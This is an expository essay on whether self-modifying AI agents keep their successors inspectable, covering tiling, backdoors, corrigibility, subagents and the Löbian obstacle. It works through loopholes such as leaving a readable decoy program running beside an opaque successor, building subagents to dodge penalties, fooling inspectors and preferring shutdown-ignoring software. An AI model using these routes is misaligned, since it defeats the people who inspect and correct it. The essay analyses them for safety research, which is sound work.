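# Whether self-modifying AI agents keep their successors open to outside inspection

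## The question, and what it means for an AI to be inspectable

A self-modifying AI agent can change its own program or write the program of another AI that will act in its place. AI safety researchers study such agents mainly to learn which of their properties would survive the change. Most of that work concerns whether an agent with a certain goal would build a successor with the same goal. Another of these properties is inspectability, which roughly means that an outsider can examine the agent and work out what it will do.

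Inspectability matters most between parties that do not trust each other. Suppose that two rival companies each run a very capable AI, and each worries that the other's AI will break into its systems or abandon a deal as soon as doing so is to its advantage. Each company agrees to let the other's engineers examine its AI. As long as the engineers can follow what they see and find nothing alarming, the companies share data and stay out of each other's markets. The arrangement works, but then one of the AIs sets out to design its replacement. The best design it can find is one that the rival's engineers could not understand, though they could still inspect a somewhat weaker design.

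The AI may well value the agreement, and may even value being open to examination, but it might still not pass that openness on to the successor it builds. Researchers say that a set of properties *tiles* if agents that have them are not motivated to remove them from themselves or their successors, so the question is whether inspectability tiles.

### Agents that build their successors

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed so far. In a standard model, the agent cannot change its policy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) drops that restriction by giving each action two parts, one that affects the outside world and one that sets the policy the agent will follow at the next step. An ordinary agent is then the special case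 that always keeps its current policy. In a second version, the action sets the agent's next goals, and the policy changes as a result. In both versions, the agent can make any change to itself at any moment.

On this picture, an agent that rewrites itself is choosing who acts next, just as it would be if it wrote a new program and ran it on another machine. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that arise once an agent is part of the world it acts on, see "no deep difference" between making a successor with your goals and holding on to those goals yourself. To such an agent, its future self is one more part of the environment. In practice, only a builder that stays switched on can watch what it has built. But the design decision is the same, so a *successor* is any agent that an agent builds or turns itself into. Demski and Garrabrant also point out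 that a successor has to be more capable than its builder to be worth building, which is why building one strains the rivals' agreement.

How would an AI choose between designs? The usual model gives it a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility. An action with a 70% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 30% chance of an outcome worth nothing has an expected utility of 7, and the agent prefers it to a certain 6. Building a particular successor is an action like any other in this respect. For a design d with possible outcomes o, the agent computes

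EU(d) = Σ P(o | d) × U(o)

and builds the design with the highest total.

Another strand of the theory is about agents that act on proofs. A formal system consists of a precise language, starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, ending with the claim to be proved. A machine can check a proof mechanically by comparing each line with the axioms and rules. An agent could therefore demand a proof that a successor will behave well before building it, although Löb's theorem, a result in logic, is an obstacle when the successor reasons as the agent does. Proofs also help with inspection, because an outsider can check one without trusting the agent that supplied it.

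### Inspectable by whom, and about what

Philosophers of science met a similar problem in computer simulations whose calculations nobody can follow. Paul Humphreys proposed in 2009 that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, accepts that opacity may be relative to a person but objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements are relevant. Opacity would be arbitrary if each person's interests determined which elements are relevant.

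The rivals do not need to know everything about each other's AI, so their agreement can state the specific question they need answered, such as whether it will attack their systems. An agent is *inspectable* if its design allows a given inspector, with a stated amount of access, time and computation, to reliably answer a stated question about it. The inspector is an outside party, possibly a rival and possibly less capable than the agent. An agent is *opaque* to an inspector who cannot do this, even one who has the full code. A claim that an AI is inspectable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inspector, the resources and the question, just as a claim that a bridge is strong enough is incomplete unless it specifies the load.

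*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access an auditor can have to an AI system. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the system and look at its outputs. White-box access covers its inner workings, such as its weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). Outside-the-box access covers training methods, documentation and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the least an auditor should have, partly because the answers to queries faithfully show how the system would behave in practice. However, those answers only show how it behaves on the queries somebody thought to make, and a rival worries about how it behaves on others.

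An inspection has to finish in time for somebody to act on the result. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes opacity as an inability to survey the steps from input to output in time for whoever must decide. A computer's speed alone does not make it opaque. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, observes that even the simplest modern calculation runs too fast for a person to follow, but that a person can still go over it afterwards. For the rivals, the deadline is the handover, so an inspection that ends a year after the successor takes charge is too late to affect it.

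Limited computation can prevent an inspector from detecting misbehaviour even with a complete description of the program. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker alters a program so that it misbehaves on one randomly chosen input and agrees with the original almost everywhere else. The defender receives a complete description of a program, altered or not, together with an input, and has to tell whether that input triggers the misbehaviour. This is easy for some kinds of program. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once, provided that all inputs are equally likely. For circuits in general, which can represent more or less any computation of moderate size, they prove under certain cryptographic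 assumptions that no efficient defence exists.

This result covers one narrow question and is not a verdict on whole agents. It establishes that two programs can be equally well behaved and equally open to view, yet differ in whether a rival with an ordinary computer can check them. The difference comes from how they were built, so a designer can pass inspectability on or drop it.

"Reliably" also needs a numerical definition. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a convenient score for probes, which are tests that examine a model's internals for some feature and return yes or no. The score is the probability that the probe returns yes when the feature is present, plus the probability that it returns no when the feature is absent, minus one. A perfect probe scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.

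### Reading, understanding, proving, monitoring

People who call a system inspectable may have any of four things in mind, and a system can have one without the others.

Calling an AI inspectable may mean only that the inspector can read its code. Creel distinguishes this from understanding how the code as written brings about its result. Large climate models are a good example of the difference. Scientists build them over many years from sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and get them to run together using "kludges", local fixes with no principled justification. Even skilled people who can read every line may be unable to say what algorithm the lines together implement.

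Understanding how an AI works is more demanding, and there are levels of such understanding. Creel notes that one can know which algorithm a program runs without knowing how the code implements it. For example, an inspector might know that an AI plans by searching through possible moves, but not which part of the code rules out moves as too harmful to consider. For neural networks, the attempt to gain this sort of understanding is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

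An inspector can prove things about an AI's behaviour without understanding how it makes decisions. For example, if every payment an AI makes has to pass through a short filter that blocks sums above a limit, an inspector who knows nothing about how the AI decides whom to pay can still prove that no larger payment will leave the system. This proof assumes, among other things, that payments can leave only through the filter. It covers every situation in which its assumptions hold, but guarantees nothing if one of them fails.

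Monitoring, by contrast, lets an inspector follow the agent's reasoning as it runs, but only in the situations that actually come up. Neural networks can also be studied either at rest or in operation. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) contrasts the usual interpretability methods, which need the network's internal states and generally observe it in operation, with a set-up in which a language model sees the weights as text and cannot run the network. The second task is closer to reading a program. If an agent reasons in plain sentences, an inspector can read them as they appear, but still has to ask whether they are the reasoning that drives the agent's behaviour.

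An agent counts as inspectable if the inspector can settle the question by any of these means or a combination of them.

An AI may be open to inspection even though, by Rice's theorem, no single algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property (trivial properties aside). In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues drew on results of this kind to argue that nobody could be sure of containing a superintelligent AI. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes their use of Rice's theorem on technical grounds. One answer in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* replies more simply that the theorem concerns all programs at once and does not stop anyone from proving things about a particular one. For example, a program that consists of the single instruction "return 0" plainly halts.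 *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, adds that people can design programs to be more transparent and predictable. That seems decisive for successors, because an AI designing its replacement chooses the program instead of facing an arbitrary one.

### Three hard cases

If a company gave its rival the complete weights of its AI, but nobody on either side could interpret them, the rival still couldn't tell whether the AI would attack. Large neural networks are usually opaque in roughly this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes this to people specifying how a model learns but not what it learns. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, found that the methods were largely confined to small or simplified models, and found no accepted measure of whether an explanation is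 faithful to what the network does.

Inspectors can use the weights to check whether the company is running the same model that it showed them last month. But whether the model is inspectable also depends on the inspector, so the answer can change even if the weights don't. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) notes that interpretability methods produce far more material than anyone can read, and suggests that AI agents take over the repetitive part of the inspection. A rival with a thousand such agents could examine more of this material than a rival with ten engineers, though it would want agents that the company under inspection had not helped build.

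The next case is a short, clear program that refers every difficult decision to an opaque tool. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was built somewhat like this. A person can follow its search through sequences of moves, but mostly not the neural networks it used to judge positions and suggest moves. Whether such an agent is inspectable depends on what the inspector wants to know. If the clear program discards every proposal that would touch the rival's systems, and the tool has no other route to the outside world, an inspector can confirm from the clear program alone that the agent will not touch those systems. To learn what the agent is trying to bring about, however, the rival would have to understand the opaque tool.

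For the purposes of inspection, an AI agent has to include everything it relies on to make decisions. Without that rule, an AI could leave its own code untouched, move all its thinking into a tool that outsiders can't inspect, and still claim to have kept a promise to stay inspectable.

In the remaining case, the agent hands over a correct proof that it will never attack, but the proof is too long for the inspector to check. A similar dispute arose over the four-colour theorem, the theorem that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken's proof used a computer to check more than a thousand configurations. As Beisbart recounts, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that such a proof is not surveyable because mathematicians cannot check it by hand. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed every configuration with a computer's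 help.

Teller's view is the more useful one for an inspector, up to a point. A proof-checking machine that the inspector built and trusts is part of the inspector's budget. But if a proof is too long even for that machine, this inspector can't settle the question, even if the proof is sound. If the agent checks the proof instead and reports the result, the inspector is relying on the agent's word, which inspection was meant to avoid.

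### Good goals, correction, and the maker's own understanding

Whether an agent is inspectable is a separate question from whether its goals are good. A ten-line program that deletes the rival's files is harmful but very easy to inspect. In *Successor alignment*, elifland and niplav define a problem that AIs themselves would face: building more capable successors that are aligned to them. An AI could solve this problem by building a successor that shares all its goals, including a sincere wish to honour the agreement, and the rival could still have no way to find that out.

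Being inspectable is also different from accepting correction, which researchers call corrigibility. Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem as getting a successor to allow changes to itself, or even help with them, when it has an incentive to resist. An inspection succeeds if it correctly shows that an agent will fight any attempt to switch it off, and an agent that nobody understands may still accept every correction.

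An agent can be clear to its maker and still be closed to outside inspection. An AI that designs a successor knows why each part is there, and may understand the design far better than any engineer at the rival company. It may also keep secrets about it. Christiano and colleagues describe earlier work by Goldwasser and others on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that whoever planted them can trigger at will. In one construction, a defender with the model's complete description has no feasible way to tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Most theory about self-modifying agents concerns how far a builder can trust what it builds. The rivals' agreement needs something more, because the party that has to be satisfied is outside the building process.

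### Design L and design O

Suppose an AI is choosing between two designs for its successor, both of which would pursue its goals faithfully. Design L can be inspected by the rival's engineers on the question named in the agreement, and would provide 100 units of utility on the AI's task. Design O is opaque to them and would provide 130. The rival's cooperation adds another 50 units, but the rival cooperates only with an agent it believes it can inspect. The numbers are invented, including the 30 units lost by making the successor inspectable.

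If the engineers judge both designs correctly, L brings 100 + 50 = 150 and O brings 130, so the AI builds L. Without the rival, L brings only 100 and O still brings 130, so the AI builds O.

The word "believes" matters, since the engineers can be wrong in two ways: they may fail to recognise that L is inspectable, or they may wrongly come to think that they can inspect O. Write q for the probability that they accept L and r for the probability that they accept O. Then

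EU(L) = 100 + 50q

EU(O) = 130 + 50r

and L comes out ahead only if q − r is greater than 0.6. That difference is the score for probes from above, applied to the engineers' judgement of the two designs. With engineers who are right about each design 90% of the time, L is worth 145 and O 135. At 80% the two designs tie at 140, and at 75% the AI does better with O, by 142.5 to 137.5. Inspection that is right three times out of four sounds respectable, and in this example it is too poor to keep the successor inspectable.

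In these calculations, the AI values inspectability only because it secures the rival's cooperation, which is worth 50 units. An AI that also valued inspectability for its own sake, at more than 30 units, would build L even without a rival.

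## Different ways an agent can value inspectability, and what each implies for its successors

An AI can value being inspectable in at least five ways. It may get a bonus for its own openness, or a bonus that also depends on the openness of whatever it builds. It may only want the inspector's cooperation. It may follow a rule against building opaque agents, or a version of that rule that also requires its successors to follow it. These lead to different successors even when the agent chooses between the same two designs as before, the inspectable L, worth 100 units on its task, and the opaque O, worth 130. The engineers judge both designs correctly and can inspect the agent's current program.

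### A bonus for being inspectable

We can ignore the rival's 50 units for now and suppose the agent gets a bonus of 40 units as long as it is itself inspectable. If it could only get a successor by overwriting its own program, this bonus would be enough to make it choose L over O, because turning itself into L would bring 100 + 40 = 140 units and turning itself into O would bring 130.

But an agent that can run a new program on another machine has a better option. It leaves its own readable program running and builds the successor beside it:

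L beside the old program: 100 + 40 = 140

O beside the old program: 130 + 40 = 170

So the agent builds O. The engineers can still examine the old program and will find it as clear as ever, but it no longer does anything important. A larger bonus wouldn't change the agent's choice, because the agent receives it with either design. With a bonus of 4,000 units, O would still be ahead by 30.

The outcome changes if the agent gets the 40 units only when it and everything it builds are inspectable. L then brings 140 units and O brings 130, so the agent builds L. Here the size of the bonus matters, because it has to exceed 30 units for the agent to prefer L.

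"Everything it builds" also has to include whatever its successors build. Otherwise the agent could build a version of L that doesn't value inspectability, let that version build O, and still collect the bonus. If the bonus covers later generations, the agent has a reason to give L the same bonus, because an L without it would build O and the original agent would lose its 40 units.

### Inspectability as a means to cooperation

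An agent may value inspectability only for the 50 units that the rival's cooperation brings. As before, it builds L while the rival is there and O once the rival has left.

The agent's choice therefore depends on how long the rival stays. Suppose the agent can choose a successor only once, and expects the rival to cooperate for a fraction p of the successor's working life. L is worth 100 + 50p and O is worth 130, so the agent builds L only if p is more than 0.6. If it can easily replace its successor at any time, it doesn't need to look ahead. It runs L until the rival leaves and then builds O, with no change in its values.

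What the rival asks to see also matters. If the agreement covers only the AI that signed it, the agent can leave its old program running for the engineers and build O beside it, for 130 + 50 = 180 units. To prevent this, the rival has to make its cooperation depend on the successors too.

### Rules against building opaque agents

An agent doesn't weigh a rule against other things it values, as it does a bonus. An agent with the rule "never build an opaque agent" will not build O, whether it would gain 130 units or 13,000 by doing so.

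However, nothing in this rule requires L to have the same rule. Suppose the agent otherwise wants as much utility on its task as it can get, and compares two versions of L. The version with the rule stays in charge and brings 100. The version without the rule soon builds O. If that version runs for a tenth of the time before O takes over, the total is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 130 = 127

and the agent prefers it. It has obeyed its own rule to the letter, and an opaque agent is in charge one generation later.

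The designers could add a level, so that the agent may build only inspectable agents that have the rule against building opaque ones. Its successor then has the simple rule, but the successor's successor needs no rule and can build O. If the two generations in between each take a tenth of the time, this route is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 130 = 124, still well above 100. Each further level delays O by one generation.

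An agent can avoid this problem by following a rule that refers to itself, which is to build only inspectable agents that have the same rule. The requirement then applies to every generation, and the agent builds a version of L with the rule and accepts 100 units. Since rewriting oneself counts as building a successor, an agent that obeys the rule also can't delete it from its own program. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a condition of this form in defining a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction. The third of its three conditions is that every sub-agent the agent creates must satisfy all three at every later step. Such a condition is much harder to enforce over many generations than to write down.

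### What the theorem on self-modification protects

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, compares three types of self-modifying agent and shows that whether an agent would keep its goals depends on how it evaluates the future.

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. In one example from the paper, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. A hedonistic agent would set the function to give the maximum score whatever happens, and lose interest in chess. The paper proves that this is an optimal plan for it.

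An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but predicts the future as if modifying itself would not change its current policy. All self-modifications therefore look equally good to it, and it may make a disastrous one by accident.

A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what it will do with the policy it would actually have after the change. In the chess example, it would foresee that a version of itself that is always satisfied would win fewer games, so it would leave the function alone. The main theorem is about this type. Let π₁ be the agent's original policy, πₜ the policy it has at step t, and h everything that has happened up to then. Q₁(h, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after h, by the original utility function. If π₁ is optimal by the realistic standard, then

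Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

for every h that the agent's own choices can lead to. In other words, whatever policy the agent has switched to, its next action is as good by the original standard as the one the original policy would have chosen. The proof goes step by step. A new policy that would act worse after even one possible observation has a lower expected value than simply keeping π₁, because every observation has some chance of occurring. An agent that has chosen optimally so far will therefore not adopt it.

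The theorem lets the agent change its program as long as its actions remain equally good. Everitt and colleagues see this as an advantage because some changes are useful, such as one that makes the program faster and leaves its behaviour essentially the same. They also assume that the utility function depends only on what the agent does in the outside world and what it observes there, not on self-modifications. They wanted to show that designers can prevent harmful self-modification without punishing self-modification itself. But under this assumption, an agent loses no utility by replacing a readable program with a faster, opaque one that behaves the same.

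The theorem therefore protects only one of the five ways to value inspectability, the bonus that depends on everything the agent builds, and protects it only in part. Building a successor on another machine is an action in the outside world, so the utility function can count it, and a realistic agent will keep caring about it. The function cannot count whether the agent's own program is readable, so the theorem does not protect the bonus for the agent's own openness.

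An agent that only wants the rival's cooperation would keep wanting it, but might not stay inspectable. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to this agent if the rival inspects the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself, but here they do, because the rival reads the program before deciding whether to cooperate.

Rules are less likely to persist. The theorem is about agents that maximise expected utility, and a rule that makes an agent give up 30 units of utility prevents it from doing that. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case, in which designers often make an agent try actions that look inferior so that it learns more about the world. A realistic agent may modify itself to stop doing this because it lowers expected utility. An agent could drop a rule against building opaque agents for the same reason,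 unless the rule also forbids successors that lack it.

Real agents also make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices fall short of the best available by up to a small amount ε. These agents discount the future, so utility one step later counts for only a fraction γ of its value now. In the worst case, the agent's loss from step t onwards can reach

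ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the most there is to lose. Take ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, with at most 1 unit of utility per step, which makes the most there is to lose 10 units. After 45 steps the agent may be losing about 1 unit, and after 67 steps all 10. This happens because a loss of 1 unit at step 45 counts for only about 0.01 today, so a change that causes it looks like a negligible error. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is slightly wrong, also by 0.01, never loses more than 0.2 in the same setting.

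These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do this badly. But an agent that sincerely wants all its successors to be inspectable could, through small errors of this sort, build one whose distant descendants are opaque.

### The same requirement for shutdown

The idea that a safety property should extend to an agent's successors is older than the question about inspection. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) required that a corrigible agent create new agents only if those are corrigible too. They used the simple example of an agent with a shutdown button and listed what its utility function should achieve. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should build successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should pursue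 its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues thought that adding penalties by hand, such as one for building agents without shutdown buttons, was generally unsatisfactory. An agent that still wants the forbidden result will search for a way to get it that the penalty's definition misses, and they consider a system that runs such a search dangerous even if the search fails. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. Likewise, an agent with a rule against building opaque successors can still see that O is worth 30 units more, so it has a reason to look for a way around the rule.

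They then examined a more careful method, called utility indifference. The agent receives its normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives a shutdown utility U_S, which rewards shutting down properly, plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The correction makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, so the agent won't give up any of its normal utility to make a press more or less likely. But the correction also removes the agent's reason to build successors that shut down when the button is pressed.

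Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose software that halts the machines on command is worth 100 in normal operation, and software that ignores the command is worth 101 because it was slightly easier to write. If somebody presses the shutdown button, the first has a shutdown utility of 0 and the second, which leaves the machines running, has −1,000. After a press, the agent also receives a correction equal to the software's normal value minus its shutdown utility, which is 100 − 0 = 100 for the safe software and 101 + 1,000 = 1,101 for the unsafe software. The agent's total is then 0 + 100 = 100 with the safe software and −1,000 + 1,101 = 101 with the unsafe software, so it prefers the unsafe software whether or not it expects a press. They prove that this holds however small the gain in normal operation and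 however large the loss at shutdown.

Designers who want an honest inspection could make the same mistake. An agent that wants the rival's 50 units has a reason to fool the engineers, and its designers could remove that reason by compensating it for the 50 units whenever the engineers reject a design. L would then be worth 150 and O 180. The agent would no longer gain anything by deceiving the engineers or by building a successor they can inspect.

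Soares and colleagues could not say how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. They argue that it should not be willing to give up everything, because it would then use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. An absolute rule about inspectable successors has the same defect. A bonus of 40 units for inspectability limits what the agent will give up, but somebody has to choose the number.

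*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to solve corrigibility by changing an agent's goal so that the agent passes corrigibility on to all its descendants. The method penalises creating agents that would not pass it on. It also lets the agent reject updates to its descendants as well as to itself, so the agent has no reason to avoid building descendants that accept correction. According to the paper, the agent performs as well as before as long as nobody requests an update. But the analysis assumes a known set of actions that create agents that would not pass corrigibility on. The paper does not fully define this set, and suggests using actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal as a near-term approximation.

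### Escaping a penalty by building a subagent

The researcher Stuart Armstrong has written since 2015 about agents that get round a restriction by creating another agent, which he calls a subagent. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, his example is an AI that must achieve a goal within a fixed amount of computation. It can use part of that computation to build a second AI that has the same goal but no such limit. Similarly, an AI confined to a box can obey the restriction while planning an unconfined copy of itself.

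His later post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) works through an example on a grid. A robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its designers want it to have little power over a red button, so they penalise it for becoming more able to reach that button than if it had done nothing. In practice, the penalty applies when the robot comes within eight squares of the red button. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so a robot on its own takes a long, winding corridor instead.

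But the robot can also assemble a second robot from three parts lying next to it. The second robot takes the short route and passes right beside the red button. The penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could get to the red button, and the first robot hasn't moved, so there is no penalty.

In another version, the penalty compares each action only with doing nothing at that step, so the robot can escape it completely. It programs the second robot to wait two turns and then do whatever serves the first robot's purposes. From then on the first robot does nothing, so the penalty is always zero, and the second robot can go anywhere.

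The trick requires the first robot to give up some control over the second. If it could order the second robot onto the red button, its own power over the button would have grown and it would be penalized. Subagents also do little to avoid a penalty for losing power. If the first robot can make the second mobile only by handing over its own legs, it can no longer reach the red button itself, and it is penalized unless the second robot obeys its orders.

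The bonus for the agent's own openness has the same flaw as these penalties, because it depends on the state of one particular agent. The limit on control also applies here. An agent includes everything it relies on to make decisions, so if the old program consulted O about what to do, O would become part of it and the old program would no longer be inspectable. To collect its 170 units, the old program has to let O act alone. The bonus therefore encourages the agent to build an opaque successor and then give up control of it.

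Armstrong also describes an "ultimate subagent", which keeps the original agent in a box inside itself and has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. For an agent with a bonus for its own openness, the equivalent would be a copy of O that stores the old program in fully readable form but never runs it.

### What counts as something the agent built

A bonus or a rule that covers everything the agent builds avoids this loophole if "everything it builds" has a definite meaning. Armstrong thinks it is almost impossible to define a subagent. He asks whether a corporation would count, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate, or an employee, or an idea that spreads among people and changes what they do. He writes in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that he feels the general problem is unsolvable. Tětek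 and colleagues see a related difficulty with self-modification. Once an agent is part of the world it acts on, there is no clear boundary between the two, and it may be impossible to define which of its actions modify the agent and which modify the world.

In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong considers defining a subagent by the information it processes. In his example, an AI wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the others. Somebody will announce the right door just after the AI goes to sleep. Before then, the AI can program a simple robot either to pick a door at random, which succeeds 1% of the time, or to act on the announcement, which always succeeds. The difference in results measures how far the robot makes its own decisions. Armstrong thought this approach would probably fail without something more, and warned that any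 imperfect definition would give the AI a reason to build a subagent just outside it. An agent with a bonus of 40 units for inspectable successors has such a reason, because any way of getting O that the definition misses is worth 170 units to it, against 140 for L.

The rivals need to settle the cases that are likely to come up, some of which are fairly easy, and they may not need a general definition to do so.

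Many tools are harmless even if nobody understands them. Suppose the agent builds an opaque program that only predicts the weather and can only display its output on a screen. The engineers can tell that the program won't attack even if they don't understand how it makes its forecasts.

An exact copy of an agent is easy to inspect on its own, because whatever the engineers have learned about the original's program applies to the copy too. A thousand copies that work together are harder to inspect, because the engineers would have to treat the group as one agent, which may be too large for their budget even if each copy is simple.

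Paying a software company to build O would clearly evade the agreement, and the rivals can say in advance that commissioning an agent counts as building it. They could also list what anyone needs to build a powerful opaque agent, such as large training runs, and ask to see any that the agent pays for. This is close to the approximation in *Corrigibility Transformation*, and it would miss any method of building O that uses nothing on the list.

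Advice is the hardest case. Suppose the agent publishes an article about efficient designs, and a stranger uses it to build O. If the agent loses the bonus whenever an opaque agent exists that would not have existed without its help, almost any useful publication could lose it 40 units. If the bonus requires that no opaque agents exist at all, the agent has a reason to sabotage other people's opaque agents. Armstrong's alternative is to limit how much influence subagents have, without having to identify them first. An opaque agent that a stranger builds and keeps on a laptop might then not matter, but he points out that a formal definition of influence may also have loopholes.

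A more promising test is whether the agent meant O to be built. This test is hard to apply to a human company because intentions are private, but if engineers can follow an inspectable agent's planning well enough to tell whether it will attack, they may also be able to tell whether it published the article in the hope that somebody would build O. The agreement would have to include this as a second question, and the engineers would have to ask it before an opaque successor takes over the planning, with enough time and access to answer it.

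## Proof-based trust in successors and the Löbian obstacle

An agent that may build only inspectable successors must check whether a proposed successor is inspectable. It could run tests, but every test leaves some chance of error, and that risk recurs with each generation. If each handover has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that a hundred in a row go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

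This is why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that demand proof before trusting a successor. Much of the later theory of self-modification starts from this paper, which came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If a proof's axioms are true, so is everything that follows from them, and the risk doesn't build up over the generations. Programs are also well suited to proofs because they run on computer chips, which are highly predictable.

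Yudkowsky conceded that a realistic AI would work very differently from the model. He compared the model to a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is far from a working chess computer, but someone who can't give it doesn't yet understand the problem. One commenter on his announcement objected that a self-improving AI could be modeled in countless ways, so work on any single model is unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied that researchers need some formal model before they can state precisely what it fails to do.

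### From "the child proved it" to "it is true"

Suppose a parent agent has a goal G and acts only when it can prove that the action serves G. It can build a successor, the child, that works the same way. Both reason in the same formal system T, which must be strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Before building the child, the parent must prove that whatever the child does will serve G.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require that a parent be able to trust a child whose particular actions it cannot predict. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If the parent could work out every move of a chess-playing child, it could play just as well without the child. The parent therefore has to reason about all the child's possible actions at once, rather than predict each action and check it.

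Write Safe(b) for "action b serves G", and □φ for "T proves φ", where φ can be any statement. The parent's argument then goes as follows:

1. The parent reads the child's design and proves that the child takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It might see, for example, that the child's motors switch on only when they receive a valid proof.
2. So □Safe(b) holds for every action b that the child takes.
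3. So Safe(b) holds for every action b that the child takes.

The move from line 2 to line 3 requires T's *soundness schema*, the principle that whatever T proves is true (□φ → φ for every φ). The parent acts on proofs in T all the time, but it accepts each conclusion because it has followed the steps. The child's proofs don't exist yet, so the parent has to accept all of them in advance.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a simpler case of the same difficulty. A machine is allowed to take some action once it has established a statement A. It builds an assistant that reasons exactly as it does, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine still can't act, because the report shows only that A is provable. It has to check every line of the proof itself, even though it already knows how the check will turn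 out. If the proof is extremely long, the machine may never be able to act, even if it has a short proof that the long one exists.

### Löb's theorem

The parent can't get the soundness schema from T because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for those statements φ that it proves anyway.

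The argument relies on T being able to express claims about its own proofs. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so whenever T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable in T. T can also prove that a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A together yield a proof of B. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. Let L be a sentence that says "if T proves L, then φ". Logicians have a standard method, which goes back to Gödel, for writing sentences that refer to themselves.
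2. Suppose T proved L. Then T would prove "if T proves L, then φ", because that is what L says. T would also prove that it proves L. Putting the two together, T would prove φ.
3. All the reasoning in step 2 can take place inside T, so T proves □L → □φ.
4. We assumed that T proves □φ → φ. So T proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is just what L says, so T proves L.
6. T therefore also proves □L, and by step 4 it proves φ.

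This works for any φ. If T proved its whole soundness schema, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1 and "attacking the rival serves G", and a parent that relied on it would approve anything. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own soundness schema. Even if T is sound, the parent can't prove this in T, so it can't approve a child that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

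### A chain of ever weaker successors

The parent can fully trust a child that uses a weaker system. Take T and add the soundness schema for T as new axioms. If T is sound, the result, T+1, is too, because the new axioms are only about proofs in T and not about proofs in T+1. Adding the soundness schema for T+1 gives T+2, and so on. Suppose the first agent reasons in T+3:

- The agent with T+3 proves that its child will act only on proofs in T+2. One of its axioms is that whatever T+2 proves is true, so it concludes that the child's actions will be safe and builds it.
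- The child with T+2 approves a successor with T+1 in the same way.
- The successor with T+1 approves one with T.
- The agent with T has no axiom about the soundness of T. It can act, but it can't approve a successor that acts on proofs in T.

An agent that starts with T+1,000 gets a thousand handovers before it reaches the same point. Giving an agent the soundness schema for T+n for every finite n doesn't remove the limit, because its child still has to use some particular T+n, which allows only finitely many more handovers.

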